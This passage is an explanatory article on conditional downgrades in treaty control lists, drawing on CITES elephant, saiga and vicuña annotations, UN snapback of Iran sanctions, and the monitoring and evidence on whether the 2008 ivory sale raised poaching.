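# Conditional downgrades: loosening treaty controls with automatic return if conditions fail

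## What a conditional downgrade is

Many international agreements control things by putting them on lists. Governments may bar nearly all trade in the items on one list, allow trade under permit in the items on another, and meet every few years to decide which items belong on which list. A conditional downgrade loosens control only while stated conditions hold, and the stricter control returns if they fail. Governments have used versions of this for trade in wild animals and plants and for United Nations sanctions on Iran. The versions differ a good deal, most of all in who checks the conditions and whether the return needs a vote.

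### The parts of the design

Suppose forty countries have a treaty on industrial chemicals that can also be used in weapons. The treaty has two lists. Members may export a List A chemical only to research laboratories, and a List B chemical to any buyer with a licence. Together the lists form a control schedule, the part of a treaty that assigns items to stricter or weaker levels of control.

One of the List A chemicals is a solvent that paint makers would like to buy. The members agree to move it to List B, and that move is the downgrade. They attach a condition, a stated fact that must stay true for the weaker control to continue. In this case, each exporting country must account for 98 per cent of the solvent it makes in a year. The members also agree on a trigger, the event or decision that starts the return to stricter control. Here the trigger is a report from the treaty's inspectors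 that a country has fallen short of 98 per cent. That country's solvent goes back to List A sixty days after the report, and this return to the stricter control is called the reversion.

The trigger can miss a failed condition or go off when the condition still holds. A country may lose a tenth of its solvent in a year when the inspectors do not visit. The condition has failed, but nobody files a report, so the solvent stays on List B. Or the inspectors may miscount, and the solvent goes back to List A even though every barrel is in its warehouse.

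Members may also set an entry requirement, which must be met only once, before the downgrade starts. An example is a register of every plant that makes the solvent. Unless the members also make the register a condition, a country that later lets it lapse keeps the weaker control.

### CITES and the Iran nuclear deal

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025). CITES calls its schedules appendices. Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) describes international trade in them for primarily commercial purposes as "essentially prohibited". Under the treaty text in InforMEA's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered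 Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, the importing country may issue an import permit only if it is satisfied that the specimen is not for primarily commercial use. Appendix II lists species that trade could come to threaten. Commercial trade in them is legal, but the exporting country must issue a permit, and only after its scientific authority advises that the export will not harm the species' survival. A move from Appendix I to Appendix II is therefore a downgrade. It requires a two-thirds vote at a conference that meets every two to three years, and the parties can attach a note, called an annotation, that limits which populations, products or quantities the listing covers.

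The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the nuclear deal that Iran made in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, including those the UN Security Council had imposed in resolutions from 2006 onwards. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose text, without annexes, is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution also allowed the UN sanctions to return through what diplomats call snapback, a reversion that happens by default unless a body acts to stop it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran violated its limits from 2019 onwards. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began snapback on 28 August 2025, and the older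 resolutions came back into force on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. The sanctions were still in effect a year later, the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but Russia regards their return as illegal.

The JCPOA fits the definitions less closely than CITES does, because the Council loosened a body of sanctions on one country, Iran, rather than moving an item from one level of a schedule to another. The other parts are all present, and in some ways they are easier to see. Iran faced an entry requirement, since the old resolutions ended only when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps. The continuing condition was that Iran keep its commitments under the deal. The trigger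 was a notification to the Council, by a government in the deal, of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".

 In plainer words, one participating government's stated belief that another had seriously failed to perform was enough to start the process.

### Three designs that resemble it

Governments can loosen a control in other ways, and the differences are clearest in what happens if nobody acts. The table applies four designs to the solvent.

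| Design | What the members agree | If nobody acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional downgrade | The solvent moves to List B | It stays on List B, however badly things go |
| Dated relief | The solvent is on List B for five years | It returns to List A on the date, however well things go |
| Renewable relief | The members suspend the List A rules for a year and vote each year on another | It returns to List A when the year runs out |
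| Conditional downgrade | The solvent is on List B while countries can account for 98 per cent of it | It stays on List B until a trigger occurs |

Under renewable relief, a country that wants the trade to continue has to win a vote every year, whereas under a conditional downgrade the burden falls on whoever suspects a breach. Exporters will usually prefer a conditional downgrade, but a government that doubts its own ability to detect cheating has reason to prefer renewable relief.

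CITES has examples of several of these. In December 2025 its parties moved the Guadalupe fur seal from Appendix I to Appendix II after Mexico pointed to its growing numbers. If the seals decline again, a government will have to propose the move back and win two-thirds of the votes, so in practice the downgrade is close to unconditional. By contrast, some export quotas expire automatically. Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, a quota that the parties set for a limited period as part of a downgrade falls to zero when the period ends, whether or not the exporting country has behaved well, and stays there until the parties set a new one.

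A date can also end a control. Resolution 2231 kept an arms embargo on Iran for five years and restrictions on missile transfers for eight. These lapsed in October 2020 and October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The resolution itself was due to end on 18 October 2025, and snapback would have ended with it. A conditional downgrade with such a date becomes unconditional if nobody triggers the return of controls before then. This helps to explain why the three European governments acted seven weeks before the deadline. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, said that if they had waited, the Council would have been unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless Iran moved openly towards a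 weapon.

### What "automatic" can mean

People often describe reversion as automatic, but the word covers quite different arrangements. In the strictest sense, it means that nobody has to decide anything, as with the CITES quota that drops to zero on a set date. Conditions about conduct are harder to handle this way. Even in the solvent treaty, where no vote takes place, inspectors have to judge whether barrels are actually missing.

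Snapback was automatic in a weaker sense, in that a decision took effect unless somebody blocked it. A government first had to complain. The old sanctions would then return in thirty days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, and a permanent member could veto that vote. The negotiators used the same technique to loosen controls. When the deal's Joint Commission recommended approval of a nuclear-related sale to Iran, the approval stood unless the Council rejected it within five working days. The drafters chose to have deadlock in the Council restore sanctions in the first case and let the sale proceed in the second.

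At the far end, reversion needs a fresh decision. Most CITES downgrades with limits work this way. For at least four years after a move to Appendix II with an annotation on products, populations or quotas, the secretariat must pass on credible reports of a significant rise in poaching or illegal trade, according to CITES's *Resolutions and Decisions Directed to the Plants Committee* (2023). The Standing Committee, which runs the treaty's business between conferences, can then call on the parties to suspend commercial trade. It can also invite the depositary government, which keeps the treaty's official text, to propose a return to Appendix I, but that proposal still needs a two-thirds majority. These downgrades are therefore conditional only in a loose sense, because the conditions are monitored and there is a set procedure for restoring the stricter listing, but it does not return automatically.

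Governments can also still dispute whether an automatic rule has taken effect. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the restored sanctions. Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had no legal basis for the meeting, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

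### Why governments want a way back

Conditional downgrades address a problem of trust. A government may think a control has become stricter than it needs to be but still refuse to loosen it, because it fears it could not restore the control later. By then others will have an interest in the trade, and some of them will have a vote on whether to restore the control.

Whether a member agrees to downgrade the solvent can depend on how reliably and quickly the control would return. Say a member gains 10 if the trade opens and goes well, loses 100 if somebody diverts the solvent to weapons while the weak control stays in place, and puts the chance of diversion at one in five. An unconditional downgrade is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to this member, which votes no. If reversion is certain, and quick enough to hold the loss to 20, the downgrade is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the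 member votes yes. But if the member gives reversion only an even chance of working, the average loss from a diversion is 60, the downgrade is worth −4, and the member votes no. Doubtful reversion may therefore be too little to win agreement, and even certain reversion doesn't help much if most of the damage comes before the control returns.

The governments negotiating with Iran faced this problem because new sanctions normally need a Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Davenport told Just Security that they included snapback because they worried about such a veto if Iran broke the deal. They could give up the old sanctions more easily because nobody could block their return.

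The evidence from CITES is more mixed. At the December 2025 conference, the parties reopened trade in saiga, a Central Asian antelope, from Kazakhstan, which had negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They refused, by 81 votes to 22, to let Namibia sell its registered ivory stocks under a proposal that would have deleted the existing limits on its elephants' listing. Safeguards alone may not explain the different outcomes, because the saiga had also made a dramatic recovery in Kazakhstan, and the parties rejected, by 70 votes to 31, a Namibian proposal on white rhinoceros that included verified trading partners and a cap of 200 kilograms a year. Many governments opposed the ivory sale because they thought it would undo the work of ending the global ivory trade, and a promise to restore the limits later might not have met that objection.

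### What it asks of the party that gets relief

The party that benefits has to accept inspections while the conditions apply. Resolution 2231 asked the IAEA to monitor Iran's nuclear commitments for their full duration, and Iran had to cooperate with the agency's requests. The party that benefits often has to act first as well. The United States told the Security Council in 2015 that the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) by two thirds and remove 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. The UN sanctions would end only after inspectors had confirmed the agreed steps.

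A country that proposes a downgrade may also have to give up any reservation it holds on the species. A reservation exempts a CITES party from a particular listing. Under CITES criteria, the parties will not consider such a country's proposal to move the species from Appendix I to Appendix II unless it agrees to withdraw the reservation within 90 days of the change, which would bind it to the Appendix II rules.

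A party will probably find it hardest to accept that others can take the relief away on grounds it disputes. Even to a country that intends to comply, relief that can be withdrawn is worth less than permanent relief, because a paint maker may hesitate to build a factory around a solvent that could go back to List A in sixty days. Iran kept a counter-threat by stating, as the resolution notes, that it would treat a return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal.

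No treaty has a schedule of AI capabilities. If governments limited a capability that seems too dangerous to leave open today, such as finding flaws in software, they might have reason to loosen the limit once defences against it improved. Defences can lapse, though, as can the safeguards that developers put on their models, so those governments would want to know beforehand whether they could bring the limit back.

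## How much is loosened: populations, products and quantities

When CITES parties loosen the control on a species, they often use an annotation to reopen only part of the trade. African elephants are the best-documented case, because the parties have been rewriting their annotation since 1997. Most African countries' elephants are in Appendix I, while those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe are in Appendix II on narrow terms. Zimbabwe complained in CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2022) that 256,000 elephants on Appendix II were "being treated as if they are on Appendix I".

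### What the elephant annotation allows

The current text, annotation A11, took effect on 5 March 2026. It lists the four populations in Appendix II "for the exclusive purpose of allowing" six kinds of trade (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II*, 2026).

Hunters may export trophies for non-commercial purposes, and live elephants may go to "appropriate and acceptable destinations". Companies may trade commercially in hides, hair and leather goods. The sixth item covers some worked ivory, for non-commercial purposes only. Namibia may export ekipas, which are traditional ivory ornaments, if each one is marked, certified and set in finished jewellery, and Zimbabwe may export ivory carvings. The Standing Committee can stop any of this trade if a country breaks the rules or the trade harms other elephant populations.

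A11 has no caps, so a country that wants to export more hides needs only the usual Appendix II permit. None of the six items covers stocks of raw ivory, which have caused most of the argument over these elephants.

### Why gaps in the list fall on the strict side

After the six items comes a default rule. All other specimens "shall be deemed to be specimens of species included in Appendix I".

Nobody who drafts such a list can think of every product. A11 has no item for elephant bone, for instance, so an exporter in Botswana who wants to sell bone for knife handles will find that it counts as Appendix I and will need the parties to add an item. If the drafters had instead put the four populations in Appendix II "except for raw ivory", the bone would be open to trade at once, and so would a tusk carved just enough to be called worked. An omission from A11 loses a trader some business but does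 the elephants no harm, and the people who lose by it have every reason to point it out. Under the reverse arrangement, officials would have to discover the loophole from trade that was already moving.

CITES parties sometimes list the goods that are controlled instead. Guggul, an Indian resin tree, entered Appendix II at the same conference that adopted A11. Its annotation covers extracts and powder but exempts finished products such as pills and perfumes. Any part of the tree that the annotation does not name is uncontrolled. That may suit a plant whose trade is mostly harmless, but it would be risky for a species just out of Appendix I.

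The strict default also applies to populations. In 2025 the parties recognised the African forest elephant as a separate species. The Appendix I entry now covers the whole genus except the savanna elephants of the four named countries (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties*). An elephant that fits none of the exceptions therefore stays under the strict rules, even if taxonomists assign it to a different species.

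A default of this kind doesn't help with vague wording inside an item. An "appropriate and acceptable" destination for a live elephant might be a game reserve or a foreign zoo, and trade is allowed to any destination that counts as acceptable. A separate CITES resolution defines the phrase, but A11 does not cite it, and the parties can change a resolution without amending the listing. Niger, supported by Kenya and Senegal, asked for a definition in 2025. The African Elephant Coalition, a group of 30 states, said in 2018 that only conservation programmes within the species' natural range should qualify, according to a CITES conference document.

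### From the 1997 transfer to the 2007 bargain

The parties put all African elephants in Appendix I in 1989. In 1997 they moved the populations of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II and allowed a limited export of raw ivory to Japan, with caps of 25.3 tonnes for Botswana, 13.8 for Namibia and 20 for Zimbabwe. The three countries had to meet several conditions before they could ship any ivory. South Africa's population was moved to Appendix II in 2000. At their 2002 conference the parties agreed to another conditional sale of 20 tonnes from Botswana, 10 from Namibia and 30 from South Africa.

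Species Survival Network's *African Elephant Facts* (2019) describes two rival proposals from 2007. One would have allowed an immediate one-off sale of up to 40 tonnes of ivory, while the other, from Kenya and Mali, would have barred ivory trade for 20 years apart from the sale already agreed. The CITES conference settled on one enlarged sale followed by a nine-year pause. Many delegates regarded the consensus among African states as a major achievement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *14th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CoP14)* (2007).

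Under the terms of the sale, governments could sell only registered ivory that they owned and that came from their own country, which ruled out seized tusks and tusks of unknown origin. They could sell only to countries whose laws and trade controls the Secretariat had verified, and those countries had to prevent re-export. Each destination could receive a single sale, under the Secretariat's supervision, and the proceeds had to go to elephant conservation and to communities in or beside elephant range.

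For the ivory they added in 2007, the parties set a cutoff date instead of a tonnage. Governments could sell only ivory they had registered by 31 January 2007, four months before the conference opened. This excluded ivory from elephants killed after that date and kept governments from adding to their stocks for the sale once they knew it was coming. In 2008 the four countries sold 101,766 kilograms to buyers in China and Japan.

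In return, the annotation barred new proposals to trade ivory from populations already in Appendix II until 2017, nine years after the sale. As worded, the ban covered only the four southern African populations, so a country whose elephants were still in Appendix I could still propose a downgrade that included an ivory sale.

### The mechanism that the parties never adopted

The southern African states expected the 2007 bargain to bring more than one ivory sale. The bargain included Decision 14.77, which required the Standing Committee to propose, by the 2013 conference, a "decision-making mechanism" for future ivory trade. The states hoped that an agreed process would replace the fight over ivory at each conference.

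The committee agreed in 2008 to have consultants study the question, but the consultants did not start until December 2011. They reported in 2012, and in 2013 the parties postponed the deadline to the 2016 conference. A working group then waited for a background paper that was due by January 2015 but did not arrive until late in November, and the group could not finish its task.

Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe proposed their own mechanism in CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for a process of trade in ivory* (2016). Under their text, the Standing Committee would authorise commercial trade in raw ivory if the exporting and importing countries met certain criteria. The exporting country would need a national elephant management plan, yearly inventories of its stocks and a sample from each tusk sold abroad. The importing country would have to register its ivory dealers and also keep samples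 and inventories. The change would have been large, because a country that met the criteria could have sold ivory without first winning two-thirds of the votes at a conference.

The three states also warned that if the conference did not approve a mechanism, they would consider the annotation *pro non scripto*, as though it had never been written. They argued that the moratorium and the mechanism were parts of one compromise, and that their elephants did not meet the criteria for Appendix I in any case. They also argued that the treaty makes no provision for annotations that add restrictions to an animal in Appendix II. The Secretariat replied that more support for this view might be useful. The parties did not adopt the three states' mechanism and have not adopted another since.

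The complaint about the broken bargain is partly justified. The other parties got their nine-year moratorium, but the southern African states never got the mechanism. They did get the 2008 sale, and nothing in the annotation made the moratorium depend on the mechanism. Decision 14.77 required a committee to propose something but could not require the conference to approve it. Had the southern African states insisted that the moratorium end early if the mechanism missed its deadline, countries opposed to ivory trade would have had a reason to finish the work. Without that condition, those countries lost nothing by delaying, because ivory stayed closed to trade as long as there was no mechanism.

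The legal argument is weaker. The three states had supported the annotation in 2007, and the parties have kept adopting such restrictions, including zero quotas for guitarfishes and wedgefishes in 2025. The argument could also have backfired. If the annotation is void, so is its default rule, which leaves the four populations in ordinary Appendix II with their ivory open to trade under permit. But the other parties could have answered that they had agreed to the downgrade only with the annotation, and that without it the elephants belonged in Appendix I. Drafters could prevent this dispute by stating in the listing what happens if the annotation is found invalid.

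### Two elephant proposals in 2025

A disagreement about whether anyone should sell ivory at all underlies the procedural dispute. Zimbabwe made the case for selling in its 2022 proposal. The four countries held about 61.6 per cent of Africa's remaining elephants at the latest continental count, and they struggle to pay for law enforcement. Much of their stockpiled ivory comes from animals that died naturally or that officials had to kill. Zimbabwe also argued that rural people who earn nothing from elephants have little reason to tolerate them, and that elephants then lose habitat outside the parks.

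Kenya, Benin and Niger opposed renewed ivory trade in 2025, arguing that it would stimulate demand worldwide and threaten smaller elephant populations in other countries. Some opponents also blame the 2008 sale for an increase in poaching. A draft proposal for the 2019 CITES conference sought to list all African elephants in Appendix I, citing the threat from demand for ivory and uncertainty about the effects of trade.

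Namibia's proposal to sell its registered stocks lost by 22 votes to 81 in November 2025, despite support from Botswana, Japan and China. Southern African countries may already have been less united by then. Before the conference, allAfrica's *Is South Africa Breaking Ranks On the Ivory Trade* (2025) reported that South Africa appeared to disagree with its neighbours on the issue.

Namibia's proposal also had a drafting problem. AFCD's *Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II at the 20th Meeting*, a list from Hong Kong's conservation department, summarises it as offering sales only to verified trading partners that would not re-export the ivory. But the proposal would have deleted the annotation, where the parties would normally write such limits, and with it the strict default for all other products.

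The same conference adopted a separate proposal from Botswana, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Namibia and Zimbabwe, which produced A11. The proposal began with a 2022 request from the parties to harmonise the rules on live elephants and simplify the annotation. Delegates from 31 African elephant states agreed on a text at Maun, Botswana, in September 2024, according to CITES (2025). The table shows what changed.

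| Subject | Old annotation (A10) | Since 5 March 2026 (A11) |
|---|---|---|
| Live elephants | Botswana and Zimbabwe could export to "appropriate and acceptable destinations"; Namibia and South Africa only to conservation programmes in the wild range | All four may export to "appropriate and acceptable destinations" |
| Leather goods | Zimbabwe could export for non-commercial purposes only | No restriction on purpose for any of the four |
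| Raw ivory | One sale from registered stocks, on conditions | No clause, so the Appendix I default applies |
| New ivory proposals | None until nine years after the sale | No clause |

Both ivory clauses have been deleted from the listing. Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Neue CITES-Handelsvorschriften ab dem 29. Juni 2026 in Kraft* (2026), a German regional authority's guide to the new rules, marks them as old text. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX amending Council Regulation (EC) No 338/97* (2026) also notes the removal of provisions on raw ivory. The deletion changed little in practice, because the sale took place in 2008 and the moratorium ran out in 2017, but it removed the listing's last reference to the promised mechanism. Any future sale will need a new clause and a two-thirds vote.

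The rewrite loosened controls on other products. Humane World for Animals, a campaign group, objected that it eased commercial trade in leather and in live elephants from Namibia and South Africa. The proposal's title referred only to live animals, so a government that read only the title would have missed the changes to leather and ivory.

### Saiga horn and vicuña wool

The saiga annotation of December 2025 is the most recent full example of a limited reopening. Saiga were already in Appendix II, but with a zero quota on commercial exports of wild specimens. Such a quota has nearly the same effect as an Appendix I listing, as Canada, Japan and China complained when the parties imposed one on guitarfishes. Kazakhstan's herd had grown from 21,000 animals in 2003 to about 3.9 million, a recovery the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) called incredible.

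Kazakhstan first proposed to exempt its own saiga from the quota in a single phrase. This would have limited the trade by population and in no other way. The amended version, which Harris, Botchwey and colleagues (2025), in *CITES CoP20 Highlights*, report passed in committee by 111 votes to 7, has four further restrictions:

- Kazakhstan may sell only whole horns that its government owns, that originate in the country and that it has stockpiled and marked.
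- Before trade starts, the Secretariat and Kazakhstan must verify that sufficient controls and tracing systems are already in place in Kazakhstan and in the buying country. They consult the Standing Committee through its chair.
- Kazakhstan supervises the first shipment to each new trading partner, to make sure that the marking and tracing work.
- The total may not exceed 30 tonnes before the next conference, which Panama will host in 2028.

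The order of the steps is sensible because Kazakhstan should learn from one shipment if a new partner's tracing system does not work. Whole horns, unlike powder, can also be marked. However, Kazakhstan helps verify its own controls and supervises its own exports, and the annotation has no similar check on later shipments. Mongolia, whose own saiga are still fragile, voted against because enforcement would be difficult.

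The underlying quota covers wild specimens, so its effect depends a good deal on how an exporter's papers describe the horn's source. A11 avoids this kind of gap. At the same conference, delegates set up a drafting group on whether to end commercial trade in saiga parts with the source code for "unknown".

The end date is also unclear. The annotation limits trade to 30 tonnes "until CoP21", when the parties are to review it and consider further trade "based on a revised proposal". This suggests that trade should stop unless the parties renew it, but this is not stated in the text. The CITES rule that an expired quota falls to zero applies to quotas set as part of a move from Appendix I, and the saiga's was not. The European Commission's draft regulation omits the review wording on the ground that it does not regulate trade, so the draft caps trade until the conference but has no rule for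 what happens afterwards.

The vicuña, a wild relative of the llama with very fine wool, is protected mainly by limits on which products can be traded. The annotation allows trade in the wool, and in cloth and clothing made from it, only if the wool was sheared from live animals. All other specimens count as Appendix I. A community that wants income from wool next year therefore has to keep its vicuñas alive. But wool from a poached animal looks much the same, so buyers need marks and papers to tell the two apart.

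The population limits on vicuña are set in unusual detail. New Zealand Government's *Trade in Endangered Species Order 2026* (2026), which writes the appendices into national law, lists the whole populations of Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador on the weaker schedule. It lists only the populations of two regions in Chile, and those of three provinces in Argentina, plus semi-captive herds in two more.

### What each limit does if a downgrade fails

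A population limit keeps legal trade away from herds that could not sustain it. If the parties allow exports only from Kazakhstan and its controls fail, exports from Mongolia are still not allowed. But a customs officer cannot tell from a tusk which side of a border the elephant lived on, so the limit depends on reliable marks and permits.

Product limits are easier to enforce, because a hide is easy to tell from a tusk. They also affect which products people have reason to kill animals for. If trade in elephant hair goes wrong, it will probably do less damage than ivory trade would, because hair is worth less. Restrictions on buyers can stop exported goods from passing through a country with weak laws into a wider market, though a country that passes the check before its first purchase may let its controls slip afterwards.

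A cap limits exports even when nobody notices that the conditions have failed. Suppose Kazakhstan exported 15 tonnes of horn a year and three years passed before anyone discovered that its partners' controls had broken down. Exports over that period would total 45 tonnes, whereas a cap of 10 tonnes a year would have limited them to 30. The cap can even be zero. In 2025 the parties moved Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer, to Appendix II with a zero quota on commercial exports of wild specimens, and Bolivia said this would give time for population studies. A downgrade with a zero quota carries very little risk but allows very little new trade. It may still not win enough votes. The parties rejected a peregrine falcon proposal from Canada and the United States despite the offer of a zero quota.

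A clearly drafted end date stops a failing trade without anyone having to prove that it is failing. A cut-off date for stocks, such as the one in January 2007, keeps products from animals killed after that date out of the legal sale.

All of these limits apply to legal trade, but opponents of ivory and saiga sales fear illegal trade at least as much. Kazakhstan's 30-tonne export limit does not cap what poachers take in Mongolia if legal sales revive demand or give smugglers cover. A smaller sale to fewer buyers probably lowers that risk, but nobody can calculate a maximum loss from an annotation. A government may therefore accept that a proposal's limits are strict and still vote against it.

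The limits matter most when restoring the stricter controls could do little to reverse the trade already allowed. Once the ivory from the 2008 sale had reached China and Japan, moving the elephants back to Appendix I would not have returned any of it. The parties therefore had to write any protection they wanted into the terms of the sale beforehand.

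## How to tell whether the conditions still hold

Terms agreed before a sale protect elephants only if somebody can tell later whether the parties are keeping them. Conditions on the controls a country has promised, such as marking tusks or licensing ivory dealers, are easier to check than conditions on results, such as the level of poaching. Inspectors can visit a store and count the unmarked tusks, but they need years of data from many countries to find out whether a sale has increased poaching, and they may still disagree about the cause.

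A country can pass a check on its controls and fail one on its results, or the reverse. Poaching may rise in a country with perfect records, or fall in one with a chaotic ivory store because the price of ivory has dropped. Checks on controls usually give earlier warning, since a store can fall into disorder long before more elephants die, but the parties can tell only from results whether they chose the right controls.

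### The seven conditions of Decision 10.1

Decision 10.1, which the CITES parties adopted in 1997, set the conditions for the first sale of ivory from Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Japan. The text in CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) has nine lettered paragraphs, of which seven are conditions and two cover how to check them. The Secretariat had to verify the conditions in consultation with African representatives, and the Standing Committee then had to agree that the countries had met them all.

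| Condition | Kind | Who checked it | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the enforcement gaps that a panel of experts had found | Controls | Secretariat staff, on visits in November 1998 | Yes, because the panel had also found gaps in Japan |
| Withdraw reservations to the elephant's Appendix I listing | Controls | The Secretariat, which reported in March 1998 | No |
| Commit to international cooperation in law enforcement | Controls | Secretariat staff, on the same visits | Partly, because cooperation needs partners |
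| Set up a way to spend ivory income on elephant conservation | Controls | Secretariat staff, on the same visits | No |
| Have a mechanism to halt trade and return the elephants to Appendix I | Procedure, including a test of results | The Standing Committee, which had to agree the mechanism | Yes, on the committee's members |
| Keep the other promises in the proposals, such as selling only registered ivory | Controls | Secretariat staff, at the auctions and in Japan in 1999 | Mostly not |
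| Agree on systems to monitor legal trade, illegal trade and poaching | Monitoring of results | The Secretariat, which reported in February 1999 | Yes, on the Secretariat and TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade |

None of the seven conditions required poaching to stay below a particular level. The only test of results was in the mechanism for halting trade, which had to apply if poaching or illegal trade escalated "owing to the resumption of legal trade". Most of the other conditions were entry requirements that the countries had to meet once, before they exported any ivory.

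IWMC's *Elephants overview*, from a group that supports wildlife trade, complained that the three exporters did not control the outcome. They could do everything the decision required of them and still lose the sale because Japan's shops kept poor records, or because poaching rose in another country. The complaint is accurate, but the parties set it up this way because a well-run store in Namibia does little good if Japanese dealers can mix its ivory with smuggled tusks.

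### What inspectors could and could not verify

Secretariat staff visited the four countries between 9 and 27 November 1998. In Botswana they learned that officials had apparently copied the paper records of ivory received before 30 October 1996 to a computer and destroyed the originals, and that the computer had then lost entries, possibly several thousand. The staff could not verify the origin of any of the older ivory. In Namibia, police guarded the store around the clock, and every tusk had a computer record.

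Japan checked ivory dealers' applications for certificates by comparing the weight of their signature seals with that of the original tusk. Carvers use about 70 per cent of an average tusk when making seal blanks. If the seals weighed more than 60 per cent of the tusk, a computer flagged the application and officials investigated. However, the scheme was voluntary, and officials had not clearly linked it to the ledgers that all dealers would soon have to keep by law.

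Other conditions left more to judgement. Decision 10.1 named joining the Lusaka Agreement, a treaty on wildlife law enforcement, as one way for the exporters to show commitment to cooperation. Namibia and Zimbabwe told the staff that they were unlikely to join, and Botswana was still considering it. The Secretariat still accepted that all three were committed, partly because they had taken part in talks on a regional protocol. To judge whether Zimbabwe had strengthened its anti-poaching work, the staff interviewed a foot patrol and noted that its boots were only of average quality. When a condition requires "commitment", it is hard to find that a country has failed to meet it or has later stopped meeting it.

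The Standing Committee cleared Namibia and Zimbabwe in February 1999 but held Botswana back, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. Botswana qualified after improving its records and settling two remaining problems with its forms and regulations. Secretariat staff then attended the auctions in April. They checked random tusks against the register, recorded every bid, reweighed each lot and watched customs officers seal the crates, according to CITES's *Verification of compliance with the precautionary undertakings for the sale and shipment* (1999). In July they inspected the seals in Tokyo and found them intact.

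The three exporters earned about $5 million. The Secretariat warned that the inspections, which covered one shipment from each country, had taken a significant amount of its staff time and money. An annual trade would need such checks every year or have to rely on weaker ones.

### Counting carcasses and seizures

CITES has two systems for monitoring results. Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE) records dead elephants, and the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS) records seizures of ivory and other elephant products. A resolution reprinted in CITES's *Decision 15.74* (2010) sets out their aims, which include assessing how far any trends are related to changes in the elephants' listing or to legal ivory sales.

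MIKE works through patrols at selected sites, including 69 in Africa, according to CITES. When rangers find a carcass, they record whether somebody killed the elephant illegally. Analysts then calculate the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE:

PIKE = illegally killed elephants found ÷ all dead elephants found

PIKE is a proportion because the raw count of poached elephants depends on how hard rangers search. If they find 20 poached elephants and 40 that died in other ways, PIKE is 20/60, or 0.33. If they had searched twice as hard and found 40 and 80, PIKE would be the same.

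PIKE is the share of dead elephants found at the chosen sites that were killed illegally. If poachers kill 20 elephants and 40 die of other causes, PIKE is 0.33. A drought that kills another 40 lowers it to 0.20, even though poaching hasn't changed. PIKE also rises more slowly than poaching. If the number of poached elephants doubles to 40 and other deaths stay at 40, PIKE rises by only half, to 0.50. It excludes elephants that die outside the chosen sites. CITES advises caution with the results because of possible biases in data quality, reporting, carcass detection and natural death rates.

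TRAFFIC runs ETIS, which covers ivory seizures worldwide since 1989. Governments should report each seizure within 90 days. Ivory that gets past customs leaves no record, so a rise in seizures can mean more smuggling or better policing. In 2016 officials seized about 40 tonnes of ivory, the most since 1989, although poaching had fallen overall. John Scanlon, then the head of the CITES Secretariat, said that more vigilant border guards might be part of the explanation. A country that reports nothing may have had no smuggling or may not have sent the form. For 2025, CITES asked countries without seizures to say so, according to World Trade Scanner's *CITES Urges Countries to Report All Ivory Seizures for 2025*.

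Neither system had secure funding in 2010. Both depended entirely on outside donors, and the parties had never created the funding mechanism they promised for ETIS. A condition on results is of little use if the monitoring can stop for lack of money, so a downgrade agreement should probably say who pays for the monitoring and what happens to the trade if they stop paying.

### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

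The first sale, in 1999, came too early for these systems to measure its effect, because MIKE began collecting data only in 2002. Save the Elephants' opinion piece *Can elephants survive a continued ivory trade ban* points out that the ivory markets of Japan, China and Taiwan kept shrinking after that sale. This is some evidence that the sale did not revive demand, but it doesn't show what happened to poaching.

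Five years of data were available from before the second sale. CITES approved China as a buyer alongside Japan in July 2008, the auctions were held in October and November, and the ivory reached Asia the following spring. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity*, treated the announcement as an experiment. They used 562 yearly PIKE figures from 77 sites in 38 countries, covering 2003 to 2013, and compared each site with its own average so that permanently dangerous sites would not distort the result. They then tested whether PIKE jumped in 2008 by more than the existing trend predicted.

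Average PIKE was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from then on. The estimated sudden jump, after allowing for trends, was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.05. Sites averaged 13.57 other deaths in 2007, which at a PIKE of 0.34 implies 7 poached elephants per site. In 2008 they averaged 13.09 other deaths, which at a PIKE of 0.47 implies 11.6 poached elephants per site, or 66 per cent more. Ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by an estimated 71 per cent or so, based on seizure data.

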